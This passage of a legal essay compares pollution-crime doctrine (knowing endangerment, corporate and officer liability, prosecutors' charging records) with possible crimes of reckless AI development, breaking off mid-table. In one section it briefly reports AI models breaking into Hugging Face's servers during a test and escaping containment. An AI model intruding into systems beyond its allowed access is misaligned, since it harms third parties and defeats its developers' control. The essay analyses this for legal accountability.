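The notes in the U.S. Code record the change but give no reason for it. Congress probably changed the test because it was too hard to meet. Nobody seems to have been convicted under the old test, since the first conviction for knowing endangerment involved a plant that federal agents searched in 1986. In 1985, a year after the change, a Senate committee drafting the water offence left out the words "substantially certain" because they tended to "discourage prosecutions".

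The drafters wanted a narrow offence. In a 1979 committee report, which the Eleventh Circuit later quoted, they said it would not reach people who made "difficult business judgments" without guilty knowledge. They meant the penalties for the occasional defendant with no respect for human life, where it was "merely fortuitous that his conduct may not have caused a disaster". That describes fairly well what many people fear from a reckless AI developer. But since 1984 prosecutors have not had to show that a defendant's disregard for life was unjustifiable, and a charge of recklessness would make that an issue again.

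### How likely the injury has to be

The first company convicted of knowing endangerment was Protex Industries, which cleaned and repainted used 55-gallon drums in Colorado. Many of the drums had held toxic chemicals, and the workers had very poor protection. Government experts testified that two of the three workers named in the charges had psychoorganic syndrome, a brain condition caused by solvents. Their form of it causes severe mood swings and loss of impulse control. All three faced a permanently higher risk of cancer.

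The trial judge in *United States v. Protex Industries, Inc* told the jury that a danger was imminent if conditions "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious bodily injury" unless someone fixed them. Protex argued that the statute required a greater likelihood of injury because it used the words "substantially certain". The Tenth Circuit disagreed in 1989, holding that those words describe the defendant's state of mind, not the odds of an injury.

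Someone who loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, aims at another person and pulls the trigger, for example, is certain that he is creating a danger, although his victim will probably survive. The Tenth Circuit reads the waste statute as requiring near-certainty about the danger, but the injury itself need only be something a reasonable person could expect.

Protex also complained that state inspectors had broken the law by never sending it the results of soil samples they took in 1984 and 1985. The court accepted this but said it was no defence, because the company had its own duty to comply. A court would probably also reject an AI developer's defence that a government institute had tested its model and raised no alarm.

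Geronimo Villegas, co-owner of a blood-testing laboratory in Brooklyn, took vials of blood home to New Jersey in 1988 and hid them among rocks on the bank of the Hudson River. That May, eighth-graders on a school trip found vials scattered along a Staten Island beach. City workers collected about 70, most of them still sealed, and tests found hepatitis B in five. Nobody was hurt, but a jury convicted Villegas on two counts of knowing endangerment and two of ordinary knowing discharge.

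In *United States v. Villegas* (1991), the trial judge, Edward Korman, had to decide how sure Villegas must have been that he was putting someone in danger, because the water statute did not say. He required awareness of a "high probability", which is less than substantial certainty but which he thought demanding enough for a crime that carries 15 years in prison. He held the evidence insufficient and acquitted Villegas of endangerment, despite the jury's guilty verdict.

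The case was marginal because, to be harmed, a child would have had to pick up one of the few infected vials, break it, get cut and catch the virus. Each step was possible, but the whole sequence was much less likely than a solvent injury to someone who cleaned chemical drums for a living.

Prosecutors appealed, but in *United States v. Plaza Health Laboratories, Inc* (1993) the Second Circuit decided the case without reaching the issue of danger. It turned to a requirement common to all four counts, that the pollution come from a "point source" such as a pipe or ditch. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Plaza Health Lab., Inc* (1993) reports that the court found a human being is not a point source, so the remaining convictions were overturned too. Villegas had left infected blood where children later found it, but no federal water pollution crime covered what he did.

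### Workers and strangers

John Borowski's factory in Massachusetts plated mirrors for aerospace guidance systems. His employees emptied the spent nickel and nitric acid baths into the sinks with plastic buckets and scoops. They testified to daily nosebleeds, chest pains and blisters, and one said the chemicals sometimes scalded him. The sinks drained into the public sewer, and the waste far exceeded federal limits. Borowski knew that his staff were in danger and that the waste exceeded the limits, and a jury convicted him and his company.

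The First Circuit overturned the convictions in *United States v. Borowski* (1992), although it called the conduct "utterly reprehensible". Under the Clean Water Act, a polluter must know that he "thereby" endangers someone, meaning by the illegal discharge. Borowski's workers faced a high probability of injury, but they would have been in the same danger if the plugs had stayed in the sinks and nothing had reached the sewer. The judges noted that Congress had a separate law for handling hazardous waste, and most of the successful prosecutions have come under that law.

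One case concerned a chemical plant in Brunswick, Georgia, where contaminated wastewater had spread across the floors of two buildings the size of football fields. Federal safety inspectors made the company build a boardwalk above it. The workers' urine contained two to five times the acceptable level of mercury. A government expert testified that anyone who fell into the most caustic liquid would suffer third-degree burns over the whole body and probably die. One worker had fallen into a pit of wastewater but showered immediately and escaped with minor burns.

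The jury in that case had evidence of what the managers knew. Alfred Taylor, who ran the plant for part of 1993, had written that it needed repairs to avert "severe safety and environmental problems". He and another manager had recommended closing at least half of it. Randall Hansen, later the chief executive, replied, "They won't let me do it." The company was bankrupt, and the plant seldom got money for repairs.

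In *United States v. Hansen* (2001), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the convictions of both men and of Hansen's father Christian, the company's founder. The two men's sentences were 78 and 46 months, and Christian's was 108 months; these also covered other pollution crimes. The court found the expert testimony, the burns and the managers' own documents sufficient, without putting a figure on the likelihood of injury.

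The court also rejected the defence that the workers had accepted the risks of their trade. The dangers were not normal hazards of the industry, because the company's similar plant in North Carolina did not have them. At Brunswick, the company had suspended nine employees who refused to go under one of the buildings to repair a pump.

Allen Elias was prosecuted after the danger he created had already injured someone. In 1996 Elias sent employees of his Idaho fertiliser company into a storage tank to clear out sludge that contained cyanide. They complained of sore throats and asked for safety equipment, but he sent them back in without it. Scott Dominguez, who was 20, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. A jury convicted Elias of knowing endangerment and other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to 17 years. There was little room to argue about the probability of harm from cyanide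 in an enclosed tank, so the main dispute was over what Elias knew.

The largest prosecution failed. In 2005 prosecutors charged the chemical company W.R. Grace and seven current or former managers over a vermiculite mine near Libby, Montana, whose dust contained asbestos. Hundreds of local people had fallen ill or died. The knowing endangerment offence for air pollution had existed only since November 1990, the year the mine closed, so for that charge prosecutors could not rely on the decades of mining that had done most of the damage. They had to concentrate on what Grace left behind, such as contaminated property that passed into local hands.

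Prosecutors therefore had to show that, after the mine closed, executives knew the remaining asbestos put people in imminent danger, even though asbestos diseases typically take decades to appear. The prosecution also failed to disclose material about an important witness, so the judge told jurors to treat his testimony with scepticism. In May 2009 the jury acquitted Grace and the three executives still on trial. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can tell whether they doubted the danger, the executives' knowledge or the witness.

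The prosecutions that succeeded, against Protex, the Brunswick managers and Elias, all involved workers who handled or stood next to the chemicals. Prosecutors lost when the people at risk were schoolchildren on a beach or residents of a town. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and Borowski and Villegas escaped partly because of the wording of the water statute. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a prosecutor can name the workers, measure their exposure and show that they complained to their boss. Members of the public usually each face a smaller risk, later and through a longer chain of events. The worst dangers from AI look more like the risk to the public.

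### Europe's broader version

One of the central offences in the European Union's Environmental Crime Directive covers unlawful discharges into air, soil or water that cause, or are "likely to cause", death, serious injury or substantial environmental damage. The danger does not have to be imminent. The directive entered into force in May 2024, and member states had until 21 May 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1203* (2024). WWF counts more than twenty offences in it, twice as many as in the 2008 law it replaced.

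To judge whether harm was likely, courts are to consider, among other things, whether the activity was hazardous and needed a permit, how far the polluter exceeded any legal limit, and whether the substance is officially classed as dangerous. In effect, evidence of abstract danger helps to prove something closer to concrete danger. Prosecutors do not have to identify a person who was about to be hurt.

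Europe also requires a lower level of fault than America does. Serious negligence is enough for many of the offences, including this one, so an executive who never noticed an obvious risk could be guilty. An American prosecutor would have to prove that he knew of the risk.

A permit protects a polluter less in Europe than an American company might expect. Conduct is unlawful despite a permit if the holder obtained the permit by fraud, corruption, extortion or coercion, or if the permit itself manifestly breaches substantive legal requirements. A similar rule for AI would prevent a developer from relying on an approval it won by hiding test results. The rule on manifest breaches is harsher because it could make a company liable even if it was honest and the regulator made a serious mistake.

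The directive also creates an aggravated offence for destroying a valuable ecosystem, or for widespread and substantial damage that is irreversible or long-lasting. This applies only if the damage happens, so creating the danger of an ecological catastrophe remains the basic offence. The directive sets a minimum for the maximum sentence that each country must make available:

| Offence | The maximum must be at least |
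|---|---|
| Intentional offence that causes a death, for the more serious types | 10 years |
| Aggravated offence | 8 years |
| Seriously negligent offence that causes a death, for the more serious types | 5 years |
| More serious types of basic offence, including dangerous discharges | 5 years |
| Other basic offences | 3 years |
| Company convicted of one of the more serious types | A fine of 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or €40 million |
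| Company convicted of another offence | A fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €24 million |

These are minimum rules, as a coalition of campaign groups stressed in the EEB's *NGO position paper on the transposition of Directive 2024/1203* (2025), and countries may go further. Most were late to adopt even the minimum. After the deadline, the European Commission sent formal letters to 23 of the 27 member states for failing to report complete national measures, according to its *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*. Denmark and Ireland received no letter because they had stayed out of the directive. Of the 25 countries it binds, only Bulgaria and Italy had therefore reported full transposition, though some of the others may have passed part of what it requires. No court has yet ruled on how probable harm must be to count as "likely".

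### One chance in a thousand

Suppose that Congress copies the American wording into a law on AI, and a frontier developer then makes two decisions. In the first, a manager lets an untested model control a heavy mechanical arm while a technician works beside it, although his engineers have told him there is a 50 per cent chance that the arm will crush the technician's hand. In the second, the chief executive publishes the weights of a new model, although the safety team has told her there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will use it to start an epidemic that kills a million people.

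Multiplying each harm by its probability gives an average harm of half a crushed hand for the first decision and 1,000 lives for the second. Yet the first is much easier to prosecute, because the technician is identifiable, the danger is immediate, and anyone could reasonably expect an injury at even odds. If the manager said that the technician had accepted the risk, a prosecutor could ask whether other laboratories let people stand beside a moving arm, much as the Eleventh Circuit compared Brunswick with North Carolina.

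The chief executive could make several arguments in her defense. Nobody could have identified who was in danger on the day of the release. The epidemic might come years later, and only after a criminal had obtained the materials and made the pathogen work. Her strongest argument is that 999 such releases in 1,000 would kill nobody. That makes it hard to show that the release "could reasonably be expected" to cause death, and even harder to show that she knew the probability was high.

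A prosecutor could try to build on Protex. The waste statute requires certainty about the danger, and the chief executive was certain that the risk existed because she had read the estimate. The prosecutor would still have to show that a 1 in 1,000 chance amounts to a danger at all. That chance may not seem very dangerous when one life is at stake, but most people would think differently if a million people could die.

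Outside criminal law, American courts have accepted this reasoning. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld limits on lead in petrol. It held that the law sets no fixed probability for danger, and that a "lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a lesser harm. Congress also used looser wording for civil suits over hazardous waste. The government can sue when waste "may present" an imminent and substantial endangerment (U.S. Code, 2008). Trilling, a former Justice Department lawyer, surveyed the government's civil suits under the waste statute and found that 59 of the 61 alleged such an endangerment.

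Criminal law has been stricter for good reasons. A civil order might make a company clean up a site or delay a release, and the judge can lift it if the fear proves groundless. A prison sentence needs stronger evidence, and the figure of 1 in 1,000 is much less reliable than a measurement of mercury in urine because no laboratory test produces it. Another team might estimate 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and a jury would have little basis for choosing among these estimates. A defendant is also entitled to fair warning of what the law forbids, and a ban on "any small chance of a very large disaster" would give very little warning.

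But a high threshold for each decision does not account for how small risks add up. If developers made 50 such releases a year, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 5 per cent a year and 40 per cent over a decade. No single release would count as an imminent danger. Borrowing the European wording would solve the problem of imminence but probably not that of probability, since few people would call a 1 in 1,000 event "likely". The German text may help prosecutors more, because it refers to discharges that "can cause" the harm, and all the official language versions of an EU law carry equal weight.

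Lawmakers could instead rely on abstract danger, as they already do for risks this small. The chance that a single drunken journey will kill someone is well below 1 in 1,000, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the particular journey was dangerous. Legislatures considered the risk of drunken journeys as a whole, set a blood alcohol limit and made it a crime to drive above it. They might similarly make it a crime to publish the weights of an AI model that scores above a set level on a test of biological weapons skills, unless specified safeguards are in place.

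An offence of this kind would have to forbid the dangerous act itself. If Congress made it a crime to endanger people by breaching a duty to publish or report, defendants could adapt Borowski's argument and say that the danger came from the model and would have been the same if they had complied. The limit would also need supporting evidence. Governments could set blood-alcohol limits because researchers had compared drivers who crashed with drivers who did not, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to work out a safe score.

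## Who is guilty: the company, its officers or its staff

Suppose a company commits a crime by publishing an AI model that scored above the legal limit on a biological weapons test. Several hundred people may have worked on the model. One team ran the test, another dismissed the score as a fluke, a product manager pushed for an early release, and the chief executive approved the release after reading a two-page summary. Prosecutors could charge the company, some of these people or both, but they would need a legal rule connecting each defendant to the crime.

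### How a company commits a crime

A company acts through people, so courts have to decide whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. Under the American federal rule, which favours prosecutors, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this rule in 1909, in a case about a railway that paid illegal rebates to a sugar shipper. The employee can be junior, and the company may be guilty even if he was disobeying its instructions. Solow and Sarachan point out that an employee's felony under the Clean Water Act is therefore also the company's, although prosecutors sometimes let the company plead guilty to negligence instead.

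The rule is harder to apply when no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In a 1987 case about cash withdrawals that the Bank of New England had failed to report, a federal appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew. On that approach, an AI developer might "know" that it was releasing a dangerous model if one team knew the test score and another knew the release date. Recklessness is harder to prove this way, because two people who each know half the facts have not consciously disregarded the risk.

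For crimes that required a guilty state of mind, English prosecutors traditionally had to find it in somebody who was the company's "directing mind and will", usually a director. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords decided that the manager of one of Tesco's several hundred supermarkets was too junior for his fault to count as the company's. Prosecutors of polluters could often avoid this problem, because the main water pollution offence imposed strict liability. In 1994 the High Court held that a housebuilder was responsible for cement its site staff had let into a stream, whether or not head office knew.

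Parliament relaxed the test in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since December 2023, a company can be convicted of fraud, bribery and certain other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within his or her authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or making decisions about, all or a substantial part of the company's activities. In 2025 the government's Crime and Policing Bill proposed extending this test to all offences. The head of model training at a frontier developer would probably meet it, but the engineer who started the training run would not. England also has some failure-to-prevent offences, under which the company must prove that it took reasonable precautions.

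The American rule can make a careful company guilty because of one bad employee. The old English rule instead gave companies a reason to keep bad news from the board. The newer test weakens that incentive, but a company might still benefit from keeping bad news among its junior staff.

### The officer who could have stopped it

To convict an individual, prosecutors usually have to show that the person committed the crime, ordered it or helped with it. They seldom have such evidence against senior managers, because other people dump the waste. American prosecutors can instead charge a manager as a responsible corporate officer, meaning someone who had the authority to prevent a violation and did not.

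The doctrine comes from food and drug law. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that relabelled drugs and shipped them to doctors. Some of the drugs were adulterated or mislabelled, and a jury convicted him of three misdemeanours under a statute that did not require fault. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions five to four, accepting that the burden might fall on someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". The majority refused to define that relation and left it to juries.

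John Park was further from the wrongdoing. He was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and worked in Philadelphia. In January 1972 federal inspectors wrote to him about rodents in a warehouse in Baltimore. According to *US v Park*, he testified that he had assigned sanitation to other managers, and that after the letter he consulted the company's vice-president for legal affairs and learned that the manager in Baltimore was dealing with the problem. Inspectors returned in March and still found evidence of rodents. Park was fined only $250, but he fought the case to the Supreme Court and lost in 1975. The prosecution had to show only that his position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so.

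The Court did allow a defence of powerlessness. A defendant who produces evidence that he could not have prevented the violation must be acquitted unless the prosecution proves otherwise beyond reasonable doubt. Delegating the work does not establish the defence, and neither does starting to fix the problem too late. In 1976 a Hawaiian food company argued unsuccessfully that it had been waiting for wire mesh to keep birds away from its rice.

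Park's crime was a misdemeanour that required no fault. Pollution prosecutors wanted to use the same doctrine for felonies that required knowledge, and they went too far in the case of Eugene D'Allesandro, who owned and ran a small waste company in Rhode Island. In July 1986 his employees took soil contaminated with toluene, a solvent, to a site that had no permit for it. The prosecutor admitted having no direct evidence that D'Allesandro knew about these shipments, but a consultant had warned D'Allesandro about two earlier ones. The judge told jurors that they did not need to find actual knowledge if D'Allesandro was responsible for the work and believed that similar illegal shipments had occurred before.

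The First Circuit threw out the company president's conviction in *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Co* (1991). Congress had made knowledge an element of the felony, so the prosecution had to prove that he knew about the charged shipments. Jurors could infer this from his role and a consultant's warnings. They could also convict him if he had deliberately avoided finding out, but not if they believed he was honestly unaware.

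Prosecutors had better evidence of knowledge against Iverson, the founder of CH2O, a chemical company in Washington State. The local sewer authority had refused three times to take the company's wastewater, which came from rinsing out used drums and contained too much metal. From 1992 the company put it into the sewer anyway. Iverson had announced his retirement but still gave orders, and he was sometimes close enough to smell the waste. He told some employees that he had a permit and others that the company would get only a slap on the wrist if caught.

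In *United States v. Iverson* (1998), Iverson argued that he was not responsible because he neither controlled the operation in practice nor had an express duty to oversee it. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that he needed only the authority to control it, whether or not he used that authority. At trial, the jury also had to find that he knew about the discharges and had the "authority and capacity" to prevent them. He was sentenced to a year in custody and fined $75,000.

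| | Misdemeanour without fault | Misdemeanour of negligence | Felony of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Park | Hong | Iverson |
| Did the company commit the violation? | Must prove | Must prove | Must prove |
| Could the defendant have prevented it? | Must prove | Must prove | Must prove |
| Defendant's state of mind | Nothing to prove | Carelessness, in principle | Knowledge of the facts |

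A job title alone is not enough to convict someone of any of these crimes, and a person without a title can still be convicted. James Hong, the polluter imprisoned for negligence alone, held no formal position in his company. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* argued that he was still a responsible officer because he controlled the company and exercised an officer's powers, and the appeals court had already agreed. Solow and Sarachan worry about combining the responsible officer doctrine with negligence. A careless manager is guilty anyway, so the doctrine seems to add nothing unless prosecutors use it to convict managers who were not careless.

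Park's crime comes closest to punishing people for their position, and it can lead to prison. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. They pleaded guilty to misdemeanours without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated, and a judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison. An appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one in 2016. However, one judge in the majority relied on the DeCosters' negligence, and the dissenter thought prison required proof of a guilty mind. Two of the three judges seem to have been unwilling to jail someone for his position alone. A crime of reckless AI development would avoid this issue if it required proof that the officer himself was reckless.

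### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. In November 2012, BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 charges and pay $4 billion in criminal fines and other penalties. Eleven were felony manslaughter charges under a law about deaths on ships. The others were for obstructing Congress, negligently polluting water and killing migratory birds.

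Prosecutors had far less success against individuals.

| Defendant | Job | Main accusation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Vidrine | BP supervisor on the rig | Manslaughter and negligent pollution | Manslaughter charges failed; guilty plea to the pollution misdemeanour; 10 months' probation |
| Robert Kaluza | BP supervisor on the rig | Manslaughter and negligent pollution | Manslaughter charges failed; acquitted of pollution |
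| David Rainey | BP vice-president | Misleading Congress and investigators about the size of the spill | One charge dismissed; acquitted of the other |
| Kurt Mix | BP engineer | Deleting messages about the size of the spill | Conviction overturned over juror misconduct; guilty plea to a misdemeanour; 6 months' probation |
| Anthony Badalamenti | Halliburton manager | Destroying evidence about the well's cement | Guilty plea to a misdemeanour; 1 year's probation |

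Nobody went to prison. Prosecutors charged only two people with causing the disaster, Vidrine and Kaluza, who had overseen a pressure test to check whether cement had sealed the well. The readings were abnormal, but the men accepted a mistaken explanation for them and the work continued. BP pleaded guilty to eleven counts of manslaughter and admitted that the two supervisors had been negligent, which under the American rule made their negligence BP's. The courts later decided that the law about deaths on ships did not cover the two men, because their jobs had nothing to do with operating the vessel. Prosecutors then dropped the remaining manslaughter charges, so BP was convicted of manslaughter but neither supervisor was.

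Many other people contributed to the explosion. BP's engineers on shore chose the well's design, Halliburton supplied the cement, and the crew of Transocean, which owned the rig, missed signs that gas was rising. Less than an hour before the explosion, Vidrine discussed the strange readings by telephone with an engineer in Houston, who did not stop the work either. A presidential commission concluded in 2011 that most of the mistakes stemmed from a failure of management. But it is hard to turn a failure of management into a charge against one manager. A prosecutor would have had to show a jury what a particular executive should have done about a pressure test he had probably never heard of.

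Defence lawyers called the supervisors scapegoats, which seems partly right. Although they were BP's most senior people on the rig, they ranked far below anyone who set budgets or company policy. But they were in charge of a test that could have prevented the disaster, so charging them was not arbitrary. Somebody fairly junior usually takes the last step before an accident, and that step is the easiest to prove. Prosecutors can more easily build a case against senior people when the wrongdoing was planned, as with Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests.

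Smaller pollution cases show a similar split between companies and people. Solow and Sarachan found 53 cases from 1987 to 2000 that combined convictions for negligence with convictions for knowing crimes. In about 36 of them, the company was convicted of the felony and individuals of the misdemeanour, while the reverse was true in only seven. Plea bargaining may explain much of this, since a company cannot go to prison and has less to lose from a felony conviction than its managers do.

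Junior employees can still face serious charges. Workers at a New Jersey vehicle repair company pumped waste chemicals into a trench that led to a creek. A trial judge dismissed hazardous waste charges against a foreman and a service manager because he thought the crime applied only to owners and operators, since they were the ones who needed a permit. The Third Circuit reinstated the charges in *United States v. Johnson & Towers, Inc.* (1984), though prosecutors still had to prove what the two men knew.

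Congress gave junior employees more protection when it rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1990. An employee doing his normal work on his employer's orders is exempt from most of the act's crimes unless the violation is "knowing and willful". For negligent endangerment, the exemption covers everyone below senior management. A law on AI could copy this, and probably should, because the engineer who releases a model will be much easier to identify than the people who decided to rush it.

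### Who can stop a training run?

At a frontier developer, the people who can stop a training run do not always have the authority to decide that it should stop. An engineer on the night shift can halt the computation in seconds, but may have permission to do so only for technical faults. A director may have the authority but not know that the run has started. The jury instruction in Iverson required both authority and capacity, so neither would clearly qualify.

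OpenAI's chief executive would almost certainly count as a responsible officer. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal safety group reviews a model's risks and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Later that year, OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that a safety committee of the board would have the power to halt a release. Under the reasoning in Iverson, the committee's members might be responsible officers even if they had never halted anything.

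The head of a safety team is in a more awkward position. If she can only give advice, she can plead that she was powerless, whereas a veto makes the public safer but also makes her a possible defendant. Under a no-fault offence like Park's, she might sensibly prefer not to have one. She would be better off under a crime of recklessness, because someone who objected in writing before the company overruled her has hardly disregarded the risk.

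Documents can show who had these powers. In April 2026 Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a university shooting. They subpoenaed organisation charts from three dates and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Charts are a reasonable start, but they may reveal little about who really decides. Better evidence would include release approvals, computer permissions, and records of an earlier time when someone delayed a model and the rest of the company accepted it.

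A corporate group's structure can also complicate a prosecution. In a separate civil complaint, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's nonprofit parent sets policy for its subsidiaries and publishes the official specifications for how its models should behave. If the people who write the safety policy and the people who train the models work for different legal entities, prosecutors may have to show which entity committed the crime before asking which of its officers could have prevented it.

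Prosecutors would still have to prove an officer's state of mind as well as their authority. D'Allesandro's appeal suggests that warnings about two earlier models would not, on their own, prove that a chief executive knew a third was dangerous. The warnings would be stronger evidence of recklessness, since two bad results are a good reason to suspect a third.

Powerlessness would be a poor defence for her, because she could have kept the model off the market even if nobody knew how to make it safe or a competitor would have released a similar one within weeks. Obeying the law is not impossible just because it is expensive. The defence would work better after the company had published the weights, but by then she would already have made the crucial decision to release them.

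### When no person commits the act

Prosecutors in all these pollution cases could point to a person who pumped, poured or failed to check something. But an AI system can give advice or break into a computer without any employee choosing that act. The system is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it. It is not an employee either, so the rule that holds a company liable for its employees' crimes does not obviously apply.

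Florida's criminal investigation into ChatGPT raises this problem. A gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in April 2025. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

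OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman said that the chatbot had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal, and that the company had volunteered information to the police (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). OpenAI has since made a similar argument against three civil suits over the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

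The accomplice theory would be difficult even if ChatGPT were a person. Florida's standard jury instructions require an accomplice to have intended the crime to take place. A librarian who tells a stranger when the campus is busy is not an accomplice to murder unless she knows what he is planning and means to help. Ikner's other questions make ChatGPT's answers look worse than the librarian's. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that he also asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. A person who had read all of this might well have guessed the plan. But there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI read it before the shooting, and guessing the plan would not make someone an accomplice unless they also intended it to succeed.

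Uthmeier seems to recognise some of these limits. He told reporters in September 2026 that you "can't lock up a company behind bars", and that his office was examining how much executives knew and how involved they were. He also called for a new law against companies with "practical control" over an AI product that takes part in a crime. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* described the criminal investigation as still ongoing, and prosecutors had not announced any charges. Later that month he asked a court to halt OpenAI's development of new models, but as part of the state's civil suit, according to Rohrer (2026) in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

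The attack on Hugging Face is a purer example, because no human criminal asked the models for help. If an OpenAI employee had deliberately broken into another company's servers for work, OpenAI would probably have been guilty of a computer crime. But the models did it during a test, and nobody has shown that any employee intended it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have begun to investigate and have subpoenaed OpenAI (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*; Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Florida's September filing alleges that OpenAI's systems carried out a series of intrusions, some of them without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). That allegation may help the state get an order restricting the company, but it would make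 it harder to prosecute any crime that requires knowledge.

To close this gap, Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that courts should treat some AI systems like employees when they decide whether a company is liable. A system would qualify if the company substantially controlled it and substantially benefited from it. The company would then be liable for harm the system caused as if a human employee had caused it. Otherwise, Diamantis warns, companies can escape liability by replacing people with software. His earlier article *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) deals with the guilty state of mind, arguing that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is stored on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

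OpenAI would probably meet the legal test for the attack on Hugging Face, since it had built the models, was running them and stood to learn from the results. It could argue that it no longer controls models once they escape from a test. But American courts do not excuse a company merely because an employee disobeyed, and an AI company should not have a defence because it built a model that disobeys.

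The proposal works less well in other situations. When a customer uses a developer's model to run an automated business, both companies have some control and both benefit, so a court might have to treat the model as having two employers. A developer that publishes its model's weights may have no control over what happens next, although publishing them could be more dangerous than keeping them private. Jurors would have to decide what a model "intended". The developer's logs might contain the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning does not always show why the model acted. If courts applied the American rule for employees in full, a developer that had taken every known precaution could still be guilty, while its executives would be no easier to convict.

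Lawmakers can avoid much of this difficulty by basing the crime on the human decision. Pollution statutes punish the people and companies that cause or allow a discharge. In the same way, prosecutors could charge a developer with recklessly testing, without adequate containment, a model that can attack other computers. They would have to prove what the developer's staff knew about the model and the test environment, but not that the model had a guilty mind.

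## What prosecutors choose to charge

Pollution statutes cover far more conduct than prosecutors take to court. A company can commit a crime by knowingly breaching almost any condition of its permit, including one about how long to keep its files. *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime* (Uhlmann, 2014) reports that in 2010 the EPA carried out 21,000 inspections and evaluations and issued 1,802 administrative penalty orders, and the Justice Department filed 172 civil suits on its behalf. Federal prosecutors brought 95 criminal cases from the EPA's investigations that year. Their choices determine what the law means in practice, as they would under any broadly worded crime of reckless AI development.

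### 828 water cases

*Illegal Discharge* (Ozymy and Jarrell, 2021) provides the longest record of prosecutors' charging choices. Ozymy and Jarrell read 2,588 summaries of criminal cases in the EPA's public database, covering 1983 to 2019, and found 828 prosecutions under the Clean Water Act. Two people coded each summary for charges, defendants and sentences, and agreed on about 95 per cent of the items. The database is missing some cases, the largest being BP's $4 billion criminal case over the Deepwater Horizon.

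The total averages about 22 cases a year nationwide, with 1,495 defendants in all. Ozymy and Jarrell sorted the cases by main theme, leaving out two they could not classify.

| Main theme | Cases | Share of the 828 | Cases with an individual as main defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal discharge | 680 | 82% | 342 |
| False reporting | 99 | 12% | 70 |
| Illegal dredging or filling | 39 | 5% | 30 |
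| Tampering with a monitoring device | 8 | 1% | 4 |

By this count, individuals were the main defendants in 54 per cent of cases, or 42 per cent by another count in the same article. Either way, they are much more common in cases about false reports than in cases about discharges. One reason may be that somebody has usually signed a false report, while several people on a shift can share responsibility for a discharge.

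Somebody went to prison in 250 of the 828 cases. The sentences in those cases total 5,269 months, an average of about 21 months per case, but a few extreme ones raise the average. Eight people who ran labour camps in Florida received 626 months between them. They recruited homeless men and often paid them in crack cocaine, and they faced a water pollution charge because the camp also piped raw sewage into a creek. Lawrence Ostler, who discharged pollutants into Puget Sound from the sewage plant he supervised, received three years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

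The fines are just as uneven. Individuals paid an average of about $61,000 in the cases where a court ordered them to pay anything, and companies about $2.6 million. A third of the companies' total came from Transocean, which paid $400 million over the Deepwater Horizon. The city of Elkins, West Virginia, paid $5,000 after its workers pumped polluted water from a landfill into a stream and altered the logs.

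In a later study of individuals only, *Prosecuting Individuals for Crimes Under the U.S. Clean Water Act*, Ozymy and Jarrell Ozymy found 359 prosecutions between 1983 and 2021, with a combined 241 years in prison. That is about eight months per prosecution on average, including those in which nobody was jailed.

### Lies, repetition and harm

Uhlmann, who had run the Justice Department's environmental crimes section for seven years, had argued that prosecutors should reserve criminal charges for cases with at least one of four aggravating features. To learn what distinguishes the violations that prosecutors treat as crimes, he and 120 law students checked the court documents for 864 defendants whom federal prosecutors had charged between 2005 and 2010. At least three students reviewed each defendant's documents.

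| Feature | What Uhlmann counted | Defendants | Share of the 864 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated violation | Violations lasting more than one day | 679 | 79% |
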